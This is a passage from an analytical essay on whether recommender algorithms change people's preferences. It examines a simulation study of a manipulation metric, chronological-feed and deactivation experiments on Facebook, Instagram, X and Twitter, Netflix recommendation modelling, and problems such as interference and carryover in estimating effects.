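| Short-horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 2.59 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | −0.93 | 0.71 |

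The long-horizon policy drove users towards 270°, where they enjoyed what they picked. With the preferences they would have had under random content, they would on balance have disliked it, so D from random is 7.49 − (−1.09) = 8.58. The short-horizon policy pushed users in the same direction, but less. The penalty reduced the long-horizon policy's D to 0.71 and its engagement by 30%, which Carroll and colleagues call a slight loss.

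They also report that the long-horizon policy is 35% worse than the short-horizon one, which is in turn 40% worse than the penalised long-horizon one. These percentages are not about D. They compare the sums of the three value columns, which are 6.33, 9.69 and 16.05. With penalty weights ν₁ and ν₂, the penalised reward works out as

(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) · actual + ν₁ · initial + ν₂ · random,

where each word stands for the value of the chosen items under those preferences. The researchers gave the three terms equal weight, which amounts to setting ν₁ and ν₂ to one third. The penalised long-horizon policy therefore won on the very sum it had trained to maximise. This shows that the training worked, but not that the sum is a good measure of harm. Separate plots of the users' tastes are better evidence, and they do show that tastes under this policy stayed closer to both baselines.

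The −0.93 in the last row means that users valued the items they picked less than their original selves would have. Their tastes had changed, but the recommender kept serving the old ones. D can therefore be low either because people's tastes stay close to the baseline or because the recommender shows them what their baseline selves would have wanted, whatever they want now. The 0.71 is also hard to interpret because the random recommender would probably not score zero against itself, and the published results include only trained policies, so they give no random-recommender score to compare it with.

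A real company would have to calculate D with the learned network. For the same two long-horizon policies, the network estimates D from random as 3.53 without the penalty (the true figure was 8.58) and 1.54 with it (the true figure was 0.71). The estimates rank the two policies correctly, and Carroll and colleagues stress that the ranking also held for the other policies they checked. But the true scores differ by a factor of twelve and the estimates by a factor of 2.3. A company that investigated only recommenders with an estimated D above 5 would have missed the manipulative one. These errors arose even though the people were simulated, the choice model was correct and the records contained many random slates.

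### What "random" means here

In the simulation, the random recommender shows the same even mix at every step, whatever the user has done. Each slate is a set of proportions rather than a list of items, and nothing is drawn at random. Users cube the shares they see, but an even mix stays even when cubed, so their idea of the catalogue remains correct throughout. This makes the simulated baseline closer to the omniscient ideal than real random slates would be. If a catalogue held two equally common kinds of video, only about a quarter of random ten-video slates would split five to five. A six-to-four split, which is more common, would make one of these users expect 77% of videos to be of one kind.

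The trained policies could choose only among six slates, each concentrated around one direction, so they could not show the even mix. D from random therefore reflects the difference between varied and narrow feeds as well as the difference between random and trained selection. A recommender that picked one of the six slates at random would also be a random baseline, but users might develop quite different preferences under it.

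Users in the simulation must also pick an item at every step. Carroll and colleagues call this unrealistic and say that adding an option to choose nothing would solve it. The assumption probably matters most for the random baseline, because random slates contain many items a given person doesn't want. By the logit formula, a user with β = 1 who picks from the even mix takes an item of negative value about 22% of the time. Real people would scroll past it or close the app. If simulated users could do the same, the baseline would depend on what they did instead, which is the same difficulty that "no recommender" has.

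Under the random recommender, preferences that start at 130° remain fairly spread out but drift towards the opposite pole from the one the trained policies favour. This must be the pole at 80°, which is 50° from where the users start, while the one at 270° is 140° away. Users lean towards tastes that are easier to satisfy, and tastes near 80° are easier to satisfy than tastes at 130°. The long-horizon policy can move users to 270° for the same reason. The change the paper calls natural therefore results from a pressure that the researchers built in when they put a peak at 80°.

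The long-horizon policy has a D of 7.57 measured from initial preferences and 8.58 measured from the random baseline, and the difference comes entirely from the baseline's drift. If the weaker peak had been at 180°, random content would presumably have drawn users part of the way towards 270°, and the same policy might have looked less manipulative against the random baseline than against initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues observe that ending up at 270° is not necessarily desirable, because engagement is not the same as value. The same reasoning applies to ending up at 80°.

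### Limits and later doubts

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation is far from a real platform. They can't guarantee that the results would carry over to real users, whose preferences depend on beliefs about the world as well as beliefs about what a feed will contain. Learning such dynamics might take much more data and more variety in it. They define preferences as whatever explains a person's choices at a given moment, which may leave out what the person wants in the long run.

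*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* finds the reasoning behind the proposal promising but says that "the execution is lacking", because people welcome some of the changes a recommender causes. For example, one of its authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. A recipe recommender that gradually changed his taste would move him away from the random baseline and could get a high D, even though he wanted the change. Distinguishing this case from manipulation requires knowing what he wants his tastes to be, and neither his choices nor his baseline preferences contain that information.

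By 2024, Carroll and colleagues had their own doubts about judging a system by people's natural preferences. A system judged this way doesn't try to help people develop further than they would have without it, and it can still change them in ways they regret. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek badly wants to be a poet but does nothing about it. Left alone, he would go on wanting it. An assistant that scores his life by those natural preferences will push him to become a poet and keep him at it. He hates being a poet once he is one, but the result still scores highly by his natural preferences.

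## What experiments that remove recommendation have measured

Instead of simulating life without a recommender, researchers can take the recommender away from a randomly chosen group of people. Large field experiments have done this either by giving people a chronological feed or by having them leave the platform. Because the groups are chosen at random, outside events affect both alike, which avoids the main fault of a before-and-after comparison. But these experiments mostly recorded what people saw, how long they stayed and how they felt about political parties. None of them measured preferences as Carroll and colleagues model them, as the value a person places on each kind of item.

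### Newest first on Facebook and Instagram

For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to run an experiment during the 2020 US presidential election. They gave a random group of consenting Facebook or Instagram users a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December, while a control group kept the usual algorithmic feed. Only the chronological group's own feeds changed. Their friends, and the newspapers and politicians they followed, kept posting for an audience that mostly still had the algorithm. In the earlier notation, the control group shows the average of Y(π) and the chronological group the average of Y(b).

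People on the chronological feed used the platforms less. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), a summary by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that participants with the algorithmic feed spent 73% more time per day than the average monthly user in the United States, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. So the chronological feed cut time by about a fifth (1.37/1.73 ≈ 0.79), and the participants were unusually heavy users to begin with.

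What people saw changed too. The last column below follows from the other two.

| Content | Share of the algorithmic feed | Relative change with the chronological feed | Implied share of the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political, Facebook | 13.5% | +15.2% | 15.6% |
| Political, Instagram | 5.3% | +4.8% | 5.6% |
| From untrustworthy sources, Facebook | 2.6% | +68.8% | 4.4% |
| From untrustworthy sources, Instagram | 1.3% | +22.1% | 1.6% |
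| Uncivil, Facebook | 3.2% | −43% | 1.8% |

Changing the feed had no significant effect on political knowledge, issue polarisation (how far apart the parties' supporters are on policy) or affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other). The samples were large enough to detect a change in affective polarisation of about 0.03 standard deviations.

That is good evidence that three months of a chronological feed had little effect on these attitudes, but attitudes to parties are only loosely related to tastes in content. The invented viewer could double the time they spend on political videos without liking the other party any less. The fall in time spent is more relevant to tastes in content, but it shows only that people used a chronological feed less while they had it. They may have found it duller even though their tastes hadn't changed.

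Despite the null results, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that the algorithm's choices affected people's feelings. Researchers asked Twitter users after each post how they felt about their own political side and the other side. Posts the engagement-based algorithm selected left people warmer towards their own side and colder towards the other than posts from the chronological timeline did. This could be a passing reaction, whereas Guess and colleagues asked about affective polarisation in general, between two weeks and three months into the experiment.

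A second experiment in the same project kept Facebook's algorithm but removed reshared posts. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics reports that content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6% and the share of political news fell by more than half. People knew less about the news as a result, but their political attitudes again showed no significant change. This makes it a little less likely that the chronological feed's effects cancelled out because it brought more untrustworthy content but less incivility. Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the project, said they didn't know why attitudes hadn't changed. Possible reasons are that three months was too short, that the platforms had already been around for a long time, and that people have other sources of information.

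### A recommender that changed during the experiment

The expression Y(π) − Y(b) assumes that π is one policy, but Facebook's ranking was changing in late 2020 while Guess and colleagues were measuring its effects. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to the feed around the election. Meta meant them to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible, especially false claims of voter fraud. The changes altered the algorithmic feed that the experiment's control group saw, and the original article by Guess and colleagues did not report them.

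Bagchi and colleagues used a separate set of Facebook data on views of links from more than a thousand news sources. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the share of views going to untrustworthy news fell by about 24%. They conclude that the emergency changes may account for a considerable part of the algorithm's apparent advantage over the chronological feed.

The chronological feed had 69% more content from untrustworthy sources than the algorithmic one. Suppose the emergency changes lowered the algorithmic feed's share of this content by 24% and did not affect the chronological feed. By a rough calculation, if the changes were in place throughout the experiment, the chronological feed would have had 28% more of it than the algorithmic feed under Facebook's ordinary ranking. If they took effect on election day, nearly six weeks in, the difference would have been about 46%.

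These figures combine two studies that define untrustworthy content differently. Guess and colleagues counted any post by a user with two or more reports, while Bagchi and colleagues used outside ratings of news sites. Bagchi and colleagues also acknowledge that the drop in their data doesn't coincide exactly with the experiment, and that a surge of election misinformation may have affected the size of the drop.

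Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their article that the results might have been different "if a different content ranking system were used as an alternative" to the usual algorithm. This only partly answers the objection, because it concerns b, the feed that people moved to, while Bagchi and colleagues are worried about π, the feed that people moved from. An estimate from those three months compares a chronological feed with the ranking Facebook used in an emergency. Bagchi and colleagues think the emergency ranking could also have affected other results, if the outcomes are related to how much untrustworthy content people see.

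Guess and colleagues registered their plans before their experiment started, but platforms don't register changes to their algorithms. The public still doesn't know the timing or effect of most of the 63 changes. Bagchi and colleagues add that a company could conceivably improve how it ranks content while it knows researchers are watching, and then change it back.

### Paying people to stay away

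In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) removed the whole platform. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to deactivate for the six weeks before the election, and the rest $25 to deactivate for one week. Giving the control group a short break made the two groups less likely to drop out at different rates or guess what the researchers hoped to find. The experiment therefore compares six weeks away with one week away.

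Most participants stayed off the platform as agreed. During the five weeks when only one group was supposed to stay away, about 15–20% of that group used the platform on a given day, compared with about 90% of the control group. But the participants were all willing to leave for the money offered. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and fewer than 0.2% entered the main sample. Allcott and colleagues weighted the sample to resemble Facebook's users in race, party, education and activity, but weighting can't correct for unrecorded differences, such as being less attached to the platform.

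This experiment tests the case in which one person deletes the app and everybody else keeps it. The researchers tracked the phones of participants who agreed, which partly showed how people used the time they had spent on the app. Control-group participants spent about 43 minutes a day in the Facebook app. People who left Facebook spent about 2 more minutes a day on Instagram, 8 more on other social apps such as YouTube, Twitter and Snapchat, and 1 more on news apps. So about 10 of the 43 minutes went to other social apps, many of which have their own recommenders. Most of the rest went to apps and activities that the researchers did not observe. People who left Instagram also spent about 8 more minutes a day on other social apps, which is about half of the 16 minutes that the control group spent on Instagram.

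Leaving either platform had effects, but mostly on what people knew and did:

- People who left Facebook did worse at telling real news events from invented ones, by 0.098 standard deviations. They seemed slightly better at rejecting misinformation, but that result was not significant.
- Political participation fell by 0.167 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.090 for Instagram, mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions online.
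- Affective polarisation fell by 0.031 and 0.030 standard deviations. Neither change was significant once the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested.
- Issue polarisation didn't change significantly, and the confidence intervals rule out an effect larger than 0.04 standard deviations in either direction.

Allcott and colleagues describe the effects on affective polarisation as small relative to the long-term trend, citing an estimate that it has grown in the US by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. At that rate, 0.031 is about a year and a half of growth, after only five weeks. The true effect may well be zero. But if it were 0.031, and if such effects added up over years on the platform, they could account for much of the trend. A five-week experiment can't show whether they add up. Allcott and colleagues conclude that any contribution from Facebook is either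 small or builds up over more than five weeks. According to *Facebook went away. Political divides didn't budge*, a summary from Stanford's SIEPR, Gentzkow thinks the platforms may also have contributed to polarisation in the past.

An earlier experiment, run before the 2018 midterm elections, had a different result. Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow randomised 2,897 Facebook users and paid some of them to leave for about a month. Allcott and colleagues report that leaving reduced issue polarisation by a significant 0.10 standard deviations and affective polarisation by a non-significant 0.06. They suggest that leaving Facebook made less difference in 2020 because people heard so much about politics elsewhere, or that the two surveys asked about different issues. If the first explanation is right, the effect of leaving Facebook depends on what else is happening at the time, so any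 estimate of it should be reported with its date.

The result closest to a change in preference is that people used the platforms less after a break from them. From the end of the payments until late December, people who had been away for six weeks still spent 23% less time on Facebook, or 15% less on Instagram, than the control group. They had also come to put slightly less trust in political information from the platform they had left. They may have wanted to use the platform less or just lost the habit, and data on time spent can't distinguish between the two.

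Even a clear change in tastes would not have shown the effect of the recommender alone, because deactivation also removes friends' posts, groups, event invitations and adverts. Participants could still use Messenger and WhatsApp. Switching to a chronological feed comes closer to removing only the recommender, though it also reduces the time people spend on everything else the platform offers.

### Twitter's control group and its friends

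When Twitter introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users worldwide on the old chronological timeline. This control group had nearly two million daily active accounts and had never had the ranked timeline. It is probably the closest anyone has come to observing people who use a large social network for years without its recommender.

Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, used this group to measure exposure. They compared it with a sample of 4% of the other accounts, which had the ranked timeline unless their owners had switched it off. For any set of tweets, they divided the proportion of the ranked group who saw at least one of them by the same proportion of the control group, and subtracted one:

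amplification = (reach in ranked group / reach in control group) − 1.

A value of 0% means the tweets reached the same proportion of both groups, and 100% means they reached twice as large a proportion of the ranked group as of the other group. A tweet counted as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second.

They applied this to 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries, between April and August 2020. In six of the seven, ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. In Germany there was no significant difference. Ranking amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43% in Canada, and the Conservatives by 176% and Labour by 112% in the UK. It generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King’s Court* (2025), later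 found the same advantage for right-leaning accounts in feeds from after Twitter changed owners. They compared each real user's algorithmic feed with the feed that user would have had at that moment with the algorithm switched off.

Both studies measured what ranking shows people, but neither measured how years of ranking changed their preferences. Twitter's control group would have been ideal for measuring that change. Researchers could have shown the control and treatment groups the same tweets and recorded which ones they chose.

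Even that test would not have shown what people would be like if nobody had ranking, because the control group followed accounts that had the ranked timeline. The algorithm had influenced what those accounts read and passed on to the control group in tweets and retweets. Statisticians call it interference when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. Huszár and colleagues state that interference rules out an unbiased estimate of ranking's causal effect, even though Twitter assigned the groups at random.

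Retweets by users with ranked timelines can raise a tweet's reach in the control group, which makes the measured amplification too low. Suppose a politician's tweets would reach 10% of users if nobody had a ranked timeline. With ranking, they reach 30% of the ranked group, and some of those people retweet them to followers in the control group, where reach rises to 15%. The measured amplification is 30/15 − 1 = 100%. Compared with a Twitter where nobody has ranking, it would be 30/10 − 1 = 200%. Huszár and colleagues say that their figures probably underestimate the true effects.

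The same problem applies to preferences. Write Y(d, p) for a person's preference when d is 1 if they have the recommender and 0 if they don't, and p is the proportion of other people who have it. An individual trial on a platform where nearly everyone has the recommender estimates Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1). The effect of recommenders on society as a whole is Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0), which splits into two parts:

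Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)] + [Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)].

The second bracket is the recommender's effect on a person through other people. The invented viewer's interest in politics was 50% with the recommender, 45% on a chronological feed while others kept the recommender, and 35% in a society without recommenders. The trial would measure only 5 points of the 15-point effect, because the other 10 come through other people.

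A larger trial doesn't solve this. If a platform took the recommender away from half its users, both groups would live among people half of whom still had it, and the comparison would be Y(1, 0.5) − Y(0, 0.5). The missing part, the effect of other people's recommenders, could also have the opposite sign from the measured part. If recommenders lead friends to talk about politics all day and this puts the viewer off the subject, the viewer might be more interested in politics in a society without recommenders than the trial suggests.

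Ranking may also change attitudes by changing what people choose to write, which *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* raises as a limit of Guess and colleagues' experiment. Allcott and colleagues likewise note that removing Facebook for everyone could alter what the media cover. Economists call these general equilibrium effects.

Twitter used differences between the control and treatment groups to improve its ranking, so the ranked timeline kept changing, partly because of the experiment itself. Huszár and colleagues' figures therefore apply to Twitter's ranking in 2020, just as Guess and colleagues' figures apply to Facebook's ranking in autumn 2020.

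### Leaving alone and leaving together

Whether someone wants to leave a platform also depends on whether other people stay. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) studied TikTok and Instagram through experiments in which college students made choices with real money at stake. The students were better off with the platforms by the standard measure of a product's value, which assumes that everyone else's use stays the same. That measure leaves out what non-users may lose when others are on a platform. With this loss included, the platforms made the students worse off overall.

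*Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief, describes an experiment with more than 1,000 US students. It defines a product market trap as a situation in which many people feel pressure to use a product because others do, although they would prefer that it didn't exist. Someone in this position would rather keep TikTok than be the only one without it, but would prefer to lose it if everyone else lost it too.

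So switching between the two versions of "no platform" can reverse the answer about what people want. A deactivation experiment covers only the first version. The students judged the two situations, but nobody knows how their tastes in videos would develop in either. They also judged whole platforms, not just the recommenders. A student might be glad to see Instagram vanish because of the pressure to post photographs, but have no complaint about how it ranks them.

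### Netflix with a worse recommender

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, simulated what would happen if Netflix filled its home page by simpler rules, but did not test this on subscribers. They estimated the model for the simulations from 35 days of viewing by about two million US users in early 2025, with a catalogue of roughly 7,000 titles.

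In the model, each title has a value for each user on each day, made up of how well it fits the user's tastes, a bonus if Netflix recommends it, and chance. The user watches the title with the highest value, or nothing if that is better. The model represents the user's tastes as a summary of what they have watched so far. The bonus is hard to estimate because Netflix recommends titles to people who would probably like them anyway. Netflix also adds small random variations to its recommendations in order to learn from them, and Zielnicki and colleagues use these variations to estimate the bonus.

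They then replaced the recommended titles but kept the number of recommendations the same. Engagement is the chance that someone watches anything on a given day. Concentration is the sum of the squares of each title's share of viewing, which rises when people collectively watch fewer different titles.

| Rule for filling the home page | Engagement | Concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
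| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation, a method of personalising that was standard around 2015 | −4% | +37.5% |

Neither of the first two rules personalises recommendations, but showing popular titles makes viewing far more concentrated, while showing random titles makes it slightly less concentrated. None of the three rules removes recommendations entirely. The home page is still full of suggestions, people can still search, and the row of half-watched programmes stays in place. This partly explains why even random recommendations reduced engagement at Netflix by only 16%.

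A five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users each gives some reason to trust the model. Netflix showed some kinds of title more often and others less, and the model predicted fairly well what viewers would watch instead, with a correlation of 0.86 between its predictions and the results. But the experiment changed recommendations only about as much as Netflix's routine tests do, and a random home page would be a far bigger change. Zielnicki and colleagues think their estimates of lost engagement are probably too low, because viewers would trust recommendations less if they were bad.

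People whom Netflix targets with a title are much more likely to watch it than an average user who gets no recommendation for it. Zielnicki and colleagues attribute 51.3% of this difference to selection, meaning that the targeted people were more likely to watch the title anyway, so this part would remain if Netflix stopped recommending it to them. Another 6.8% is the effect of a recommendation on an average user, and 41.9% comes from targeting people who respond to recommendations more strongly than average. But the model estimates the tastes behind the selection share from what people had already watched on Netflix, where earlier recommendations had influenced their choices.

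Other researchers have changed feeds without a platform's help. *Algorithms Shift Polarization. Why Does Policy Still Miss the Real Problem?* (Becker, 2025) describes an experiment, published in *Science* in November 2025, that used a browser extension to rerank people's X feeds as they loaded. Becker counts it among the clearest causal evidence so far that algorithms shape political polarisation. Because the extension could only reorder what X supplied, the experiment can show whether one ranking makes people more hostile than another, but not how hostile they would be with neither.

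## People who have already lived with recommenders

Most participants in the experiments on chronological feeds and deactivation had used recommenders for years before researchers took one away. Twitter's control group, which had never had the ranked timeline, is the main exception. A "no recommender" baseline can therefore mean either what someone would be like if they had never had a recommender or what they become once they stop using one.

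Call the person's actual preference A. Call their preference after giving up the recommender W, for withdrawn, and the preference they would have if they had never had one N, for never exposed. Then

A − N = (A − W) + (W − N).

An experiment that removes the recommender estimates the first bracket. The second bracket is carryover, an effect of earlier exposure that lasts after the exposure ends. The invented viewer's interest in politics is 50% after two years with the recommender and would have been 45% with a chronological feed instead. If the app had switched to the chronological feed only for the last seven weeks, the viewer might have ended at 49%. An experiment would then find an effect of 1 point, and the other 4 points would be carryover.

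Researchers need W to predict what will happen if a government makes platforms switch off their recommenders next year, and N to judge whether recommenders are to blame for what the public is interested in today. They can observe W by randomising today's users, but it is too late to observe N for most of those users.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no significant change in political attitudes after the algorithm was switched off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, point out that this could happen even if the algorithm had changed people's attitudes earlier, because those changes could persist without it. They therefore ran an experiment that tested switching an algorithm on as well as off.

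In July 2023, the survey company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month and asked which feed they were using. Of these, 76% used the algorithmic feed, which is the default, and 24% used the chronological feed. Without X's involvement, the researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them $2.50 to stay on it for about seven weeks and answer a second survey. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had started on the chronological feed, and 580 of them switched to the algorithmic one. The other 3,759 had started on the algorithmic feed, and 1,841 of them switched to the chronological one. The researchers compared each group of switchers with the people who had started on the same feed and stayed there.

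The researchers combined all their questions about policy and current news into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off moved the index 0.02 standard deviations in the same direction, which is not significantly different from zero. Neither switch affected party identification or affective polarisation. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, said in *X’s feed algorithm shifts users’ political opinions to the right* (Dolan, 2026) that effects of this size are small by convention but appeared after just seven weeks.

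The raw averages at the end of the experiment show the pattern more fully.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities (average) | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Finds the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Has a negative view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
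| Follows any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

After seven weeks with the algorithm, users who had been on the chronological feed were roughly where the algorithm's established users already were. The established users didn't move when the algorithm was turned off for the same length of time.

The asymmetry between the two effects is unlikely to be due to chance. If the effects were equal and opposite, the estimates would add up to about zero. They add up to 0.14, which is nearly three standard errors from zero by a rough calculation from the published p-values. This check is needed because similar effects can fall on either side of the significance threshold by chance, so one significant and one non-significant result aren't enough to establish an asymmetry.

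### The accounts people keep following

Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry comes partly from the list of accounts each person follows. Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed had 58% fewer posts from news organisations, 27% more from political activists and 20% more conservative posts, but only 3% more liberal posts. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. People who switched away from it kept following much the same kinds of account as those who stayed on it.

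The extension also showed what people who had switched to the algorithmic feed would have seen if they had gone back to the chronological one. At the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds had about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout, a difference that did not exist before the experiment. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end, so the figure is imprecise, but it is good evidence that follow lists carry content over from one feed to the other.

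The evidence that follow lists also make the algorithm's effects on opinions persist is weaker. Nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again, and the researchers inferred persistence by combining results from two different groups. Nature Asia's *X’s algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) nevertheless describes the effects as "shown to persist" after users return to a chronological feed. University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) states that continued following "explains the asymmetry", while Gauthier and colleagues write only that it helps to explain it, and Widmer calls it a "proposed mechanism".

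The change in follow lists also looks too small to account for the whole effect. Among participants who shared their account names, switching the algorithm on raised the proportion following any conservative account from 8.0% to 11.7%. If only the extra 3.7% had changed their opinions, each would have had to move by more than three standard deviations to shift the average by 0.12. This isn't a problem for the explanation while the algorithm is on, because the algorithm also shows people accounts they don't follow, and people who already followed conservatives may have added more. But once the algorithm is off, the follow list alone would have to sustain the effect, and only about a tenth of the established algorithm users followed any conservative account.

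Opinions may also last without reinforcement from the feed. Someone who has decided that a criminal investigation is an attack on democracy can go on believing it without seeing more posts that say so. A further experiment could separate these explanations by switching the algorithm on, switching it off again, and removing the newly followed accounts for a random half of the participants.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that follow lists may also explain why leaving a platform has had political effects when switching to a chronological feed has not. People who switch feeds still see the accounts they follow, but people who leave do not. The comparison gives this idea only limited support, partly because leaving also removes much more than followed accounts. In addition, although leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation, the drop in reported support for Trump after leaving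 in 2020 missed the significance threshold set in advance.

### People who chose the chronological feed

The X experiment randomly assigned who switched feeds but not which feed people started on, and the two starting groups differed. Since the algorithmic feed is the default, people who started on the chronological feed had generally chosen it. Compared with those who started on the algorithmic feed, they were slightly older, more often white (82% against 77%) and more often had a college education (63% against 56%). They also used X more often and were more likely to use it for serious news.

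Suppose these people also react more strongly to what they read, and chose the chronological feed for that reason. Switching the algorithm on would then affect them, while switching it off would do nothing to the less sensitive majority, because it had never had much effect on them. The results would look much the same as they do now even if there were no carryover.

Gauthier and colleagues tested in two ways whether differences between the groups, such as age, education or habits, explained the asymmetry. First, they reweighted each group to match the other's social and demographic characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. Second, they used everything they had recorded before the experiment to predict who would be on the chronological feed. If group differences explained the asymmetry, people who resembled chronological users should have responded like them whichever feed they had been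 on, but they didn't. The researchers also checked that the results did not come from people dropping out.

Neither test can detect a trait that the survey didn't measure and that its other questions don't predict. Gauthier and colleagues give autonomy and desire for control as examples, and accept that such traits may contribute to the asymmetry. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, raises the same limitation in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), though she considers the study rigorous. The close match between new and established algorithm users in the table favours carryover a little, since the sensitivity explanation gives no reason to expect it. But the table's figures are raw averages for groups that differ in age and education, so the match could be a coincidence.

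Many of the chronological users had probably used Twitter's ranked timeline before giving it up, so switching the algorithm on must have returned some of them to it. Twitter had introduced ranking in 2016, and the survey asked which feed they were using in July 2023. Most had presumably used Facebook or YouTube as well.

The follow-list explanation doesn't easily account for this. If people keep following the accounts they started following while using the algorithm, its former users should already have been following the kind of activists it promotes, and a second period with it should have changed little. Perhaps most of the chronological users had spent little time on the ranked timeline. Or perhaps the 2023 algorithm promoted different accounts than earlier versions did, which is plausible because Elon Musk had bought the company more than six months before the experiment. In that case,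 the experiment measured the effect of a new version on people who may still have been affected by an old one.

### Slow fading hides an effect, but equally in both directions

Suppose that years with a recommender have moved a person 0.5 standard deviations from where they would otherwise be, and that the shift fades by 2% a week once they stop. After seven weeks,

0.5 × 0.98⁷ ≈ 0.434

is left. An experiment that compared this person with someone who kept the recommender would find a difference of 0.066, about 13% of the full effect. It would take 34 weeks for half the shift to disappear, and more than two years for nine-tenths of it to go.

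Slow fading does not explain the X result, because the same model predicts as large an effect from switching on as from switching off. For the shift to stay at 0.5 while the person uses the recommender, each week of use must add 0.01 to replace the 2% that fades. A newcomer who gains 0.01 a week, and loses 2% of what they have gained so far, reaches 0.5 × (1 − 0.98⁷) ≈ 0.066 after seven weeks. A different rate of fading would change both effects by the same amount. Even with no fading, seven weeks of use would add as much to an established user's shift as to a newcomer's, so people who stopped would end up with a smaller shift than those who continued.

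The results also count against a hidden effect of this size. The published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 for the effect of switching off, where negative numbers mean a move in a liberal direction. An effect of −0.066 lies outside this interval.

An asymmetry between switching the algorithm on and switching it off requires a change that builds up, levels off and then isn't undone. Follow lists could produce such a change. Suppose the algorithm introduces a person to one appealing activist a week, there are only six such activists, and the person follows them all and never unfollows anyone. Each account they follow moves them by 0.02 standard deviations. A newcomer reaches 0.12 after six weeks and stays there. An established user already follows all six, so switching the algorithm off makes no difference. If the supply of appealing activists never ran out,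 people who kept the algorithm would go on adding accounts, and the experiment would find an effect of switching it off.

The table compares these two invented cases with a third, in which the recommender causes a permanent change that takes two years of steady use to complete.

| What the recommender does | Seven weeks on, for a newcomer | Seven weeks off, for an established user | Full effect, compared with never having had it |
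|---|---|---|---|
| Causes a shift that fades by 2% a week | +0.066 | −0.066 | 0.50 |
| Introduces six accounts, which the person follows for good | +0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Causes a permanent change over two years | +0.034 | 0 | 0.50 |

In the last two rows, switching the recommender off has no effect, even though its full effects are 0.12 and 0.50. Switching off a recommender that had never affected anyone would also have no effect. So when an experiment finds no effect of switching off, we learn something about W but almost nothing about N. We learn more about N from an experiment that switches the recommender on, provided that the participants are new to it.

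### Looking for people without a history

To estimate N directly, researchers need people who have never had a recommender but otherwise resemble those who have. Epidemiologists call this condition positivity. If L stands for the characteristics that matter, such as age, country and upbringing, and E is 1 for people who have been exposed and 0 for people who haven't, the condition is

0 < P(E = 1 | L) < 1

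for every L in the population under study. In words, every kind of person must include some who have been exposed and some who haven't. If everyone of a certain kind has used recommenders, no amount of data on them will show what such people are like without one. A statistical model will still produce a figure by extrapolating from other kinds of people, but then the figure depends on the model's assumptions about how the two kinds differ.

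Almost all 25-year-olds in rich countries who got their first smartphone at twelve have used recommenders. The few who haven't may have grown up in a strict religious community or may dislike screens, so their tastes would probably be unusual even if they had used recommenders.

New users are the easiest alternative to find. A platform could give a random half of its new accounts a chronological feed from the first day and compare the two halves years later. The X experiment studied only people who already used X frequently, so it does not show how the algorithm would affect someone new to the platform, as the sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán told Science Media Centre Spain. But a person who joins X in 2026 has probably spent years on YouTube, TikTok or Instagram. The trial would therefore estimate only what people would be like if they had never had X's recommender, rather than any recommender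 at all. Even the chronological half might get some recommendations, since a new account's feed is empty until its owner follows someone, and platforms often suggest whom to follow.

Children have the shortest histories with recommenders. But parents decide which children get a phone, so children with and without recommenders also differ in family background. Children's tastes also change quickly whatever they watch, and the effect of a recommender on a ten-year-old may be a poor guide to what it has done to a forty-year-old.

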